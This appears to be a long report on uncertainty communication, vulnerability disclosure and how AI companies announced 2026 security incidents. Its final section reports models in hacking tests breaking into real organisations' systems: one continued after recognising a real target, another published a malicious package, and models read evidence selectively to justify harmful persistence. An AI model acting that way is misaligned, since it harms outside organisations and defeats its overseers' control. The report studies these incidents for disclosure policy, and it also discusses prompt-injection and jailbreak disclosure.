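Stating uncertainty protects trust after bad news, but it doesn't seem to raise trust beforehand. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had null results. The seven studies without major flaws in their method also showed no overall effect.

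These results are compatible with the vaccine experiments because the two concern different moments. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, participants in most research on uncertainty see a single message and never find out whether it was right. The experiment by Batteux and colleagues produced both results with the same people. The two groups' trust differed by 0.01 standard deviations before the bad news and by 0.34 after it. A developer who tests a caveat only by asking for readers' immediate reactions would probably conclude that it makes no difference and miss its main benefit.

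An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked Americans what they believed about vaccine safety (601 people) or extreme weather (1,001 people). Participants then read evidence that might fit or contradict those beliefs, with or without a statement of doubt. The statement of doubt lowered trust in the evidence among people who agreed with it and raised trust among those who disagreed.

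Expressing doubt in a message therefore made people's trust depend less on whether the evidence fitted their beliefs. In the vaccine study, each standard deviation increase in how well the evidence fitted people's beliefs raised their trust in the information by 0.58 standard deviations when the message expressed no doubt, and by about 0.24 when it did. In the weather study, expressing doubt reduced this effect from 0.50 to about 0.10. By the same logic, a cautious all-clear about a chatbot might lose some trust among its fans and gain some among its critics, so a survey of all users might show no change.

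This may explain some of the null results, but the evidence is mixed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020) ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, and found that prior beliefs did not influence how people responded to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues (2025) suggest that the messages in those experiments may not have been contentious enough.

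Trust in a message is also a poor measure of whether people have taken it in. Participants who believed that vaccines were safe trusted a cautious denial of a link to facial paralysis less than a flat denial. Yet they also became more likely to suspect a link, so they had absorbed the doubt. If the doubt is real, a safety notice should lead people to share it.

The effect of admitting doubt also depends on the kind of doubt. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found no positive effects from reporting that experts disagree, whereas reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covered 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, by 0.09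 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement had a small negative effect.

Vague statements of uncertainty reduce trust more than numerical ones. In a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, described in Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in COVID statistics but left trust in their source unchanged. Telling people only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. An AI company that writes "the true rate may differ" instead of giving a range would be using the kind of wording that reduced trust more.

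### British statements about beef and BSE

The British government's statements about beef show the harm false reassurance can do outside an experiment. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. One theory was that it would behave like scrapie, a related sheep disease that isn't known to infect people. In February 1989 an expert working party told the government that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health.

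The next year, vets diagnosed a similar disease in a pet cat. If BSE had passed to cats, it might also pass to people. During the scare that followed, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, made a public show of feeding his daughter a hamburger. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the government kept telling the public until 1996 that beef was safe and that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that Stephen Dorrell, a former health secretary, had said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later called that statement a mistake.

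On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant CJD, is also fatal. By October 2000 it had killed 77 people and doctors knew of seven more who had it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. Because the disease can take many years to appear, other families could not know whether it would affect them too.

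A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, took two and a half years. Its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reports that the government did not lie and that it believed the risk to people was remote. But the government was so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that it ran a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry judged to be a mistake. When the risk proved real, people felt betrayed.

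The inquiry's account of how sincere officials misled the public is its most useful part for anyone writing about AI flaws. As scientists learned more about BSE, the comparison with scrapie became less convincing and transmission to humans seemed more likely. Officials did not hide the new findings, but they kept repeating the old conclusion and did not tell people that the risk now seemed higher.

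"Beef is safe" also depended on a condition that some of the statements left out. The government had introduced precautions in case BSE could infect people, and beef was safe only if farmers, slaughterhouses and inspectors followed them. Without that condition, the BSE Inquiry said, the statements conveyed "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible". An AI company would make the same mistake if it tested an agent with every safeguard switched on, then called it safe without mentioning the safeguards.

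The people responsible for applying and enforcing the precautions hadn't heard about the possible danger either. An inspector who thinks BSE can't infect people has less reason to be strict about a tedious rule, so the reassurance may have made beef more dangerous as well as misrepresenting the danger. Businesses that build on an AI model could be in a similar position, since they often decide whether to keep the model's access limited.

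It is harder to say what franker statements would have achieved. Some people would probably have stopped eating beef in 1990, and farmers would have lost income over a risk that most experts considered remote. The inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight, but its main recommendation does not depend on the outcome. The Independent reported its advice that a scientific committee should not water down its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public. People might eat beef whether they are told the risk is "remote" or that there is "no conceivable risk", but only the first description leaves room for later evidence.

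### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

The sense of betrayal over BSE fits the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1993 claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. If he was right, a developer that loses trust through one false reassurance can't expect to regain it with one accurate notice.

In the vaccine experiments, a single piece of bad news lowered trust sharply, but this doesn't show that bad news lowers trust more than equally good news raises it. To show that, researchers would also need to give people good news of the same size, for example that a vaccine announced as 60% effective was really 80% effective, and find that trust rose by less than it fell after the bad news. Matching good and bad news is even harder outside the laboratory, because the opposite of an accident is an uneventful day, which newspapers don't report.

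Research on health advice suggests that reversals don't always reduce trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which a change to recommended antibiotic treatments did not affect the credibility of doctors or medical experts. In another, about red meat and cancer, changed guidance from a single source did less damage than disagreement among researchers. Reminders that COVID advice had changed lowered experts' credibility, but by less if people had first read that such changes are expected and a sign of scientific progress.

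People can also recover trust. *Trust in Transition*, a study of vaccination and long COVID in the UK, draws on Finnish research into parents who had refused some or all vaccines for their children. The Finnish researchers separate mistrust, a general suspicion of institutions, from distrust, a sudden loss of trust that usually follows an unexpected harm from a vaccine. They argue that professionals can restore trust after such a loss by taking patients' concerns seriously and making sure patients get medical and financial help when the harm is confirmed. Their evidence is parents' own accounts, not measurements of how fast trust changed.

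Slovic's claim is plausible as a warning, but these studies don't support a rule that trust always takes longer to win than to lose. How much trust is lost seems to depend on what people had been led to expect and how the organisation treats those it has harmed.

### The costs of needless alarm

Officials have reason to fear causing a scare. In July 1999, US health bodies advised doctors to postpone hepatitis B vaccination for most newborns, as a precaution over a preservative containing mercury. They had no evidence that the preservative had harmed any child. Manufacturers soon supplied a vaccine without the preservative, but newborn vaccination took years to recover. Hospitals had changed their routines after the warning, and they were slower to change them back once they were told the problem was over.

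Reversals of this kind are hard to explain even when both decisions are sensible. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, warns that people can take a revised policy as evidence that the earlier advice was unstable or political. It recommends explaining what has changed, what hasn't, and on what evidence. For a developer that disables a feature over a suspected flaw, this means planning how to explain restoring it.

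Stating uncertainty can also do harm. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review article, cites researchers who argue that communicating uncertainty may "do more harm than good". Several experiments give them some support. Gretton and Mastroianni describe one in Spain about an imaginary flu outbreak, in which expressing uncertainty lowered trust in the health ministry even when the message explained that knowledge of health risks is never perfect. In a study of COVID vaccines that Stedtnitz and colleagues discuss, a message stressing uncertainty made people less willing to get vaccinated, especially those who were already reluctant. But that message contained no figures, while the comparison message contained very high ones, so its vagueness may have been the problem.

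People can also use uncertainty to delay action, as some opponents of tobacco regulation and climate action have done by playing up scientific doubt. In comments to Undark, Dries acknowledged this danger but did not accept it as a reason for silence. Asked whether officials should ever leave out an uncertainty to achieve a health goal, Dries called it a question of values, because someone has to weigh informing people against, for instance, getting more of them vaccinated.

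Openness can sometimes prevent overreaction. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasts in which stating the uncertainty led people to take more precautions when they were needed and fewer when they weren't. When a forecast gives the chance of frost, for example, people can compare it with the cost of protecting their plants. Users of an AI agent could make a similar comparison if a notice told them how likely an attack was and what it could do.

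### When confident reassurance pays

A simple inequality sums up the choice between a confident message and a cautious one. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its terms for an AI notice. Confident reassurance pays only if

B > p × L

where B is the immediate benefit of sounding confident instead of cautious, p is the chance that the message will prove wrong, and L is the extra loss if it does. "Extra" means the loss beyond what a cautious message would have suffered from the same bad news.

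If trust is all that matters, the experiment by Batteux and colleagues gives rough estimates of L, the trust lost when a confident claim proves wrong, and B, the trust gained by sounding confident. L was 0.34 standard deviations. B was close to zero, since both groups began with the same trust, so even a small chance of error would make confidence not worth the risk. But the experiment was small, and B could be as high as about 0.2 within its margin of error. Confidence would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong was below about 60%. The meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues makes such a large benefit unlikely, because it found that stating uncertainty usually doesn't reduce trust in the speaker.

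The benefit of a confident notice can be much larger when alarm would do real damage. As an invented example, suppose the notice stops 1,000 people from abandoning a tool that helps them, and the extra loss if it proves wrong would be as bad as 20,000 people abandoning the tool. On average, the notice does more good than harm if its chance of being wrong is below 5%. An error rate that low might be realistic for an ordinary software flaw with a tested patch, but it would be optimistic for prompt injection, because attackers keep changing their methods.

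Companies also issue more than one notice. If each confident notice has an independent 5% chance of proving wrong, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 40%. People may then doubt the others too, so the loss from one error could grow with the number of earlier reassurances.

The inequality differs for the company and its users because the company loses trust only if people discover the error. If the chance of discovery is q, the company's expected loss is p × q × L. Users can be harmed whether or not anyone traces the harm to the flaw. If there is a 20% chance that the reassurance is false and a 10% chance that people would discover the error, the company has a 2% chance of losing trust, while its users have a 20% chance of relying on a false statement. Fear of losing trust is therefore a weak incentive for honesty about flaws that are hard to detect, such as one that lets an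 attacker hijack an agent while its log looks normal.

The loss can also shrink with time. Participants in the vaccine experiments learned of the error almost immediately, but Batteux and colleagues point out that after a real delay many people will have forgotten the first message and won't see a contradiction. Gummer's hamburger is still famous, though, and Batteux and colleagues add that in a crisis the media are likely to remind people of the earlier message.

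### From governments and vaccines to AI companies

The basic finding probably carries over to AI, because people generally react badly to news that is worse than they were told to expect. The size of the effect may differ, though, because participants in the British experiment started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.13 on a five-point scale. Batteux and colleagues also suggest that people may see a politician who admits uncertainty as honest but a doctor who does so as incompetent. An AI company that admits it doesn't know how its own model will behave could get either reaction.

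Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study of side effects from an acne medicine in which people found the messenger less credible when it gave a range instead of a single figure. A fairly narrow range did not reduce a local doctor's credibility, but it did reduce a pharmaceutical company's. AI companies probably resemble the pharmaceutical company more than the doctor because they also have something to sell, so giving a range may hurt their credibility more at first than the vaccine experiments suggest. Having an independent tester publish the figures might help, although none of these studies tested that.

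Giving a range for an attack success rate protects a developer best when later results fall inside it, but these rates can change a lot. Gray Swan's stronger attacker, for example, succeeded far more often than any ordinary margin of error around the weaker attacker's result would have suggested. A developer that had published such a margin would have looked precise and still been badly wrong. Developers need to state that future attackers may be more skilled than the test attacker, and most of that uncertainty can be expressed only in words.

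Outside researchers will sometimes dispute a company's account of a flaw, and people react worse to disagreement among experts than to other kinds of doubt. The company can't avoid this by leaving the dispute out of its account, since the researchers can publish their own. It may be able to reduce the damage by agreeing with them beforehand on which facts both sides accept.

AI notices also differ from a single vaccine announcement in that they recur. Models change every few months, and each release brings new test results and caveats. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time. Readers might come to expect change and take it calmly, or they might stop reading.

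A company could be tempted to misuse the vaccine results. If admitting doubt limits the damage from later bad news, the easiest policy is to add "our understanding may change" to every notice, however strong or weak the evidence. That might protect the company's reputation, but users couldn't tell a well-tested fix from a hopeful guess. Dries told Undark that the aim should be to deserve trust and not merely to keep it, since trust in someone untrustworthy does harm. A developer that follows this advice would match the doubt it expresses to the strength of its evidence.

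## How much technical detail to publish

Readers need to see some of a company's evidence to judge whether its doubts match that evidence. The most convincing evidence of an AI flaw is often a working attack, which criminals could also use. But technical detail includes much more than the attack, and a company can publish most of the rest while keeping the attack secret.

### Six layers of detail

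Suppose an assistant sometimes obeys commands hidden in emails. A complete account of the flaw would have six layers, which the table lists roughly from safest to most dangerous to publish.

| Layer | Who gains most from it | What people may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| That the flaw exists | Anyone using the product or choosing one | The product has no known flaw |
| Who is affected | Users, and businesses that build on the model | The flaw is in someone else's version |
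| What it can lead to | Users, and people whose data the product handles | It is a minor malfunction |
| How often it works | People weighing the danger against the benefits | A "possible" attack hardly ever succeeds |
| Its cause | Defenders, and developers of similar products | The fix removed the cause, when it only blocked one route |
| How to reproduce it | Researchers checking the claim, developers testing a fix, attackers | The company's account is right because nobody has contradicted it |

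Ordinary users mostly need the first four layers. Someone deciding whether to connect the assistant to their mailbox needs to know that the assistant could send their files to a stranger, not just that it has "a security issue". They don't need the exact wording of an attack.

Attackers gain a little from almost every layer of technical detail that is published. For example, group-chat attacks had a 100% success rate on the LivePI benchmark. Publishing that result gives businesses a good reason to keep their agents out of group chats, but it also shows attackers where to try first.

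Even the first layer can be missing from public records. Security teams look up software flaws in a public catalogue, where each is identified by a CVE number. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for "server-side issues", meaning flaws in systems on its own computers. Customers have nothing to install for these flaws, so leaving them out makes sense for a catalogue people use to find out what to update. But a buyer who searches it for a hosted assistant and finds nothing has learned very little about the assistant's safety.

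### Openness and secrecy

One argument for openness is that outsiders catch mistakes. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is a recent example. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the software because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem before it became public. If more people had seen the bugs in 2024, someone might have challenged the judgement that they were harmless, but that person might also have been an attacker.

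Publishing technical detail also lets people check reassuring claims. If a developer publishes an attack success rate without the test method, readers have to trust its choice of attacker. That choice can determine the result, as it did in Gray Swan's tests with a weaker and a stronger attacker.

The main argument for secrecy is that instructions for an attack help attackers far more than they help ordinary users. Users can't repair a model themselves, and a working attack can spread much faster than a fix.

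Which argument is stronger depends partly on how easily attackers could find the flaw on their own. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game in which vendors disclose flaws by releasing updates, users decide whether installing them is worth the trouble, and a hacker looks for flaws to exploit. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort, because the hacker would then probably have found the flaw anyway. When searching takes a lot of effort, an update may alert the hacker to a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden, leaving users who don't install it worse off.

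AI makes it easier to search for flaws, which favours disclosure, but it also makes small hints more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A company may therefore be unable to assume that a vague description will keep the method secret.

### How a deadline speeds up a fix

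Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the people who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed period, traditionally about 90 days. The vendor gets time to prepare a patch, and the threat of publication gives it a reason to hurry.

A simple model shows why vendors may need that threat. Suppose that fixing a flaw in t days costs the vendor K/t, so that halving the time doubles the cost, and that attacks do h worth of harm to users each day until the fix arrives. The total cost to everyone is K/t + ht, which is lowest when t = √(K/h). But the vendor bears only a share s of the harm, so it minimises K/t + sht and takes √(K/(sh)) days, which is longer.

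If K is 3,600h, the best time to fix the flaw is 60 days, but a vendor that bears a quarter of the harm will take 120. If a researcher will publish on day 60, and publication would quadruple the daily harm, each day of delay after that would cost the vendor a quarter of 4h, or h, which is just enough to deter further delay. The vendor therefore finishes on day 60, before publication can lead to extra attacks.

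*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) develops this argument in a fuller model, in which a planner acting for society decides how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the secrecy period to get the patch released sooner.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) tested whether disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner, using records from SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Disclosure raised the probability that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. The data came from real cases, not an experiment, so other differences between the flaws may explain part of the effect.

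Deadlines seem to have worked for HP's Zero-Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors. eWEEK reported that nine years of the programme's data showed vendors producing patches faster in response to deadlines, and that the programme cut its deadline from 180 days to 120. Microsoft replied that faster is not always better.

Events in 2026 gave some support to Microsoft's objection. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November, the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Within days, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that rushed patching was causing failures. A deadline can be too short even if vendors meet it, because the patch they release may be faulty.

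### Why AI models strain the bargain

A deadline works by pushing the vendor to release a patch sooner, but some AI flaws have no patch. In the model above, the threat of publication does not change what a vendor does if it cannot fix the flaw, so publishing on day 60 would leave users facing harm of 4h a day indefinitely.

Publishing can still help if users can protect themselves. Suppose that a published detail multiplies attacks by a, but lets users avoid a share p of the harm those attacks would do. The total harm changes by a factor of a(1 − p), so publication reduces harm only if

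p > 1 − 1/a

A general warning that increased attacks by 10% would be worthwhile if it helped people avoid more than about 9% of the harm. A recipe that quadrupled attacks would have to help them avoid more than 75%, which it almost certainly wouldn't, because knowing the recipe adds little to what users can do to protect themselves. For prompt injection, their best protection is to limit the agent's access, and to do that they only need to know that the flaw exists, whether it affects them and what it can lead to.

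A flaw in one company's model may also exist in its rivals' models. If the company fixes the flaw and publishes how to exploit it, it may expose another company's customers. The finder can warn the other companies first, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The common reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose could help those companies quickly work out whether a report concerns their products and versions.

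Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can release a safer version later but can't recall the copies that people already have. This matters most for jailbreaks, because someone who wants help with something harmful can keep using the vulnerable version. A jailbreak recipe for that version may never become safe to publish. With prompt injection, the person running the model is the likely victim and has a reason to upgrade.

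Developers of hosted models have less need than developers of ordinary software to keep the details of a vulnerability secret, because they don't have to wait for most users to install an update. Businesses that stay on an older version of a model still need time to move to a newer one.

### Transluce's rules

Transluce's disclosure policy addresses several of these problems. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public, particularly if there is evidence that this will reduce harm. For systems already available to the public, it generally won't delay publication more than 60 days after notifying the developer. The two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If Transluce reasonably believes that the flaw could affect other systems, it may also tell the developers of those systems and the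 platforms that host them.

Transluce has no fixed notice period for behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to tell the developer before publishing, considering whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping the flaw private would help or harm public safety. Suppose a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions and nobody knows how to stop it quickly. Two months of secrecy would keep users and their families from choosing a safer product, while publication would give attackers little they could use.

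Transluce's policy has a gap for exploitable flaws that have no feasible fix. Its definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so some prompt injections would probably fall under the case-by-case rules instead of the 60-day limit. Transluce could then publish immediately or wait longer than 60 days, and users would not know when to expect a warning.

Transluce's policy also allows it to withhold information, even when disclosure would otherwise be due, if publishing it would foreseeably do more harm than good. An example is specific details that would help someone produce a biological or chemical weapon. Transluce is especially cautious about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may sometimes give the developer more specific information than it gives the public.

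Another exception protects the tests. Transluce tries to provide representative examples that others can reproduce, but it may withhold some of the attack texts. If it published all of them, a developer could train its model to resist those exact texts and then pass a repeat of the test, which could falsely reassure the public while the broader flaw remained.

Developers who retaliate against researchers, or who have no reasonable policy protecting them from legal action, may get no advance notice. Transluce may also remove sensitive personal information from its reports. For users, the most troubling exception is binding agreements, such as non-disclosure agreements that an evaluator signs to get privileged access to a model. These could prevent Transluce from following its normal rules, although it promises to try to honour the spirit of those rules. The public can't tell an evaluator who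 has found a flaw and can't talk about it from one who has found nothing. Evaluators could reduce this risk by announcing which tests such agreements cover.

### The PHP leak

The PHP flaws severely tested coordinated disclosure in October 2026. People used AI to find these flaws, which were in ordinary software and not in an AI model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, while the security company Wiz independently discovered both. Sabin (2026) calls the finding "one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date" in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*.

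The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready, because AI models can quickly produce exploits for newly discovered flaws. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), they almost succeeded. Most of the dates in the table below come from *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The date of the first attacks comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

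| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The security team opened an advisory on the more serious flaw |
| 25 September | Developers proposed a fix |
| 17 October | Observers saw the first attack attempts |
| 18 October | Developers finished the fix |
| 20 October | Advance notice went out, and details leaked the same day |
| 21 October | PHP released the patches, a day earlier than planned |

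Someone posted about the flaws anonymously on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and removed the post after screenshots had spread. A picture of the attack tool and a short video also leaked. The security company watchTowr then confirmed publicly that the flaws were real. The attack attempts on 17 October suggest that secrecy may already have failed before any of this, although they don't show how the attackers learned of the flaws.

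The rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of what people needed to know to protect themselves. Some accounts rated the danger 10 out of 10, when the official score was 9.2. One list of affected versions included PHP 6, which was never released. The most common advice was to switch off one setting, but this helped only against the less discussed of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the official temporary measure for the other flaw. A website owner who followed the popular advice could have felt protected while still exposed to the more dangerous flaw.

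People also knew how much damage an attack could do before they knew how difficult it was. Many sites went offline as a precaution. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency) that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks had gone offline anyway.

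In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) wrote on 27 October that it had taken days to find even one breach that anyone could reliably link to the flaws. He doubts that everyone's precautions explain this, because attackers could still have reached a huge number of neglected sites. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

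Installing the patch quickly was sensible either way, since it caused most owners little trouble. The decision to take a bank offline was harder and depended on how well the attack worked, which nobody could say with confidence on the first day. Admitting this uncertainty in an official notice might have prevented some of the alarm without making the flaw sound harmless.

The calmer reports were soon out of date too. Ferreira's article of 4 November ran under the headline that a new chained exploit "ravages servers". On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the route the patches had closed.

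OpenAI's reassurance also went further than the evidence. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and nobody can rule out that a careful attacker found them earlier and left no trace.

### New rules for flaws in other people's software

OpenAI has had rules for reporting flaws in other people's software since September 2025, when it published its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). After the PHP case it proposed a more detailed plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

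1. The software's maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect others, such as hosting providers and security vendors, get a head start.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
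5. After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early based on each one's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. They give each organisation only the details its job requires. A company watching for attacks might learn what traces they leave in network logs, while a team testing the fix might get a working exploit.

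Telling more organisations gives them time to prepare but makes a leak more likely. If each of 70 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. Under the plan, responders reconsider the timing if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, if a public patch reveals it, or if a stalled fix increases the danger. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and it has asked maintainers and others how long the secret period should last.

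Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports to vendors and maintainers from 1 January 2027. After a patch becomes available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. It already allows only seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw.

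Anthropic's two reasons are that AI can now help developers write fixes faster and that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company gives no rediscovery rate, but the PHP case fits its argument, since Calif and Wiz independently found one of the same flaws. If the chance of someone else finding a flaw were, say, 20% in each 30-day period, it would be about 49% over 90 days.

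Shorter deadlines will put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic says it will include a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many findings. It will also negotiate longer periods for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Some serious flaws Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago had already passed the limit in its existing policy without public disclosure, and it has given their maintainers another 30 days.

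None of these rules commits either company to tell users about a flaw in its own models within 30 days. But they do distinguish between telling the public that a flaw exists and publishing the full method, and AI developers could do the same for their own products.

### What to publish at once and what can wait

When a model flaw has no complete fix, the developer should tell users about it as soon as it confirms the flaw, without waiting for a patch. Users should learn which products the flaw affects, what it can lead to and anything they can do to reduce the danger. The developer should publish the attack's success rate, with the test conditions, as soon as someone has measured it. Until then, it should say plainly that it doesn't know how often the attack works.

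A general explanation of the cause can usually be published at the same time. Attackers already know, for example, that a model can't reliably separate commands from data. A more exact explanation should wait if it would lead them to the attack method.

Working attack instructions should go first to the affected developers and to a few independent testers, who can tell the public whether they reproduced the result. Everyone else can have them once the affected products have an effective fix and people have had time to install it. Anthropic's 30 days is a reasonable starting point for that wait. If no fix ever comes, instructions that would mainly help people do serious harm should stay private. For a behavioural flaw such as flattery, there is usually no attacker to help, so researchers can publish nearly everything at once and keep back only enough test questions to check a later fix.

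A developer can justify delaying even the first layer when a real fix is weeks away, users can do nothing useful in the meantime, and a hint could reveal the attack. It should set a publication deadline before work on the fix begins, and publish early if the flaw leaks or attacks start. It should write the notice the same day, including the correct protective steps, so accurate advice is ready if rumours start before the deadline.

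## How AI companies have announced flaws and incidents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these incidents happened while the companies or their partners were testing the models, often with the usual safeguards switched off.

These announcements are unusually easy to check because investigators, reporters and the companies themselves kept publishing for months afterwards. Some early statements turned out to be wrong, and others were true but supported different conclusions once later facts came out.

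The table gives the main dates, taken from the companies' own posts and Ortutay's Associated Press article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Case | Event | Company knew | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 21 July |
| Anthropic, tests at Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
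| OpenAI, tests at Irregular | May | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, tests at Irregular | May | Late July | 5 August |
| Google, tests at Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About two months later | 9 October |

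A long gap between an incident and its announcement can mean that the company was slow to discover it, slow to disclose it, or both. In several of these cases, companies took far longer to discover the incident than to disclose it.

### One fault at Irregular, announced four times

Irregular runs hacking tests for AI developers. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden text. In the tests that went wrong, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left their machines online. Some of the models attacked real organisations, usually mistaking them for part of the exercise.

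OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin searching for incidents on 23 July. Anthropic identified three the next day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an attack on a real website that happened to have the same name as an imaginary target. Google confirmed its three break-ins only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

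*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Irregular also said that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it discovered the misconfiguration and told Irregular.

Because the breaches were announced separately, anyone following the news that summer read about four companies losing control of four models. Constantin argues that the breaches mostly came from one problem at one supplier, and so are better evidence of how developers manage their suppliers than of what models can do. The series of announcements therefore made the models look more alarming than they were, while each announcement alone made the supplier's problem look smaller.

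Irregular could have corrected the public list early. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Its spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and there were "no current open issues". That may have been true if it meant that Irregular had repaired the test environment, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing more would come out. Irregular probably knew the list was incomplete, because it says it had already told the developers concerned, which would include Google.

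Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, so Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up. The same post contains evidence against this description. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

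Anthropic's fuller assessment in September gave more weight to the models' behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic identified two faults: reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and persisting with a task even when that could cause harm. The July description was incomplete rather than false, because the misconfiguration still explains how the models got online but not why some carried on.

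Anthropic's count of incidents turned out to be wrong. In July it said that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and found three incidents. In September it explained that these were the runs in which it had believed access was possible. Its search, which relied on AI agents, had missed others. When it checked those, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If the July statement had said "the runs that we believe had internet access", its description of the runs would have remained accurate.

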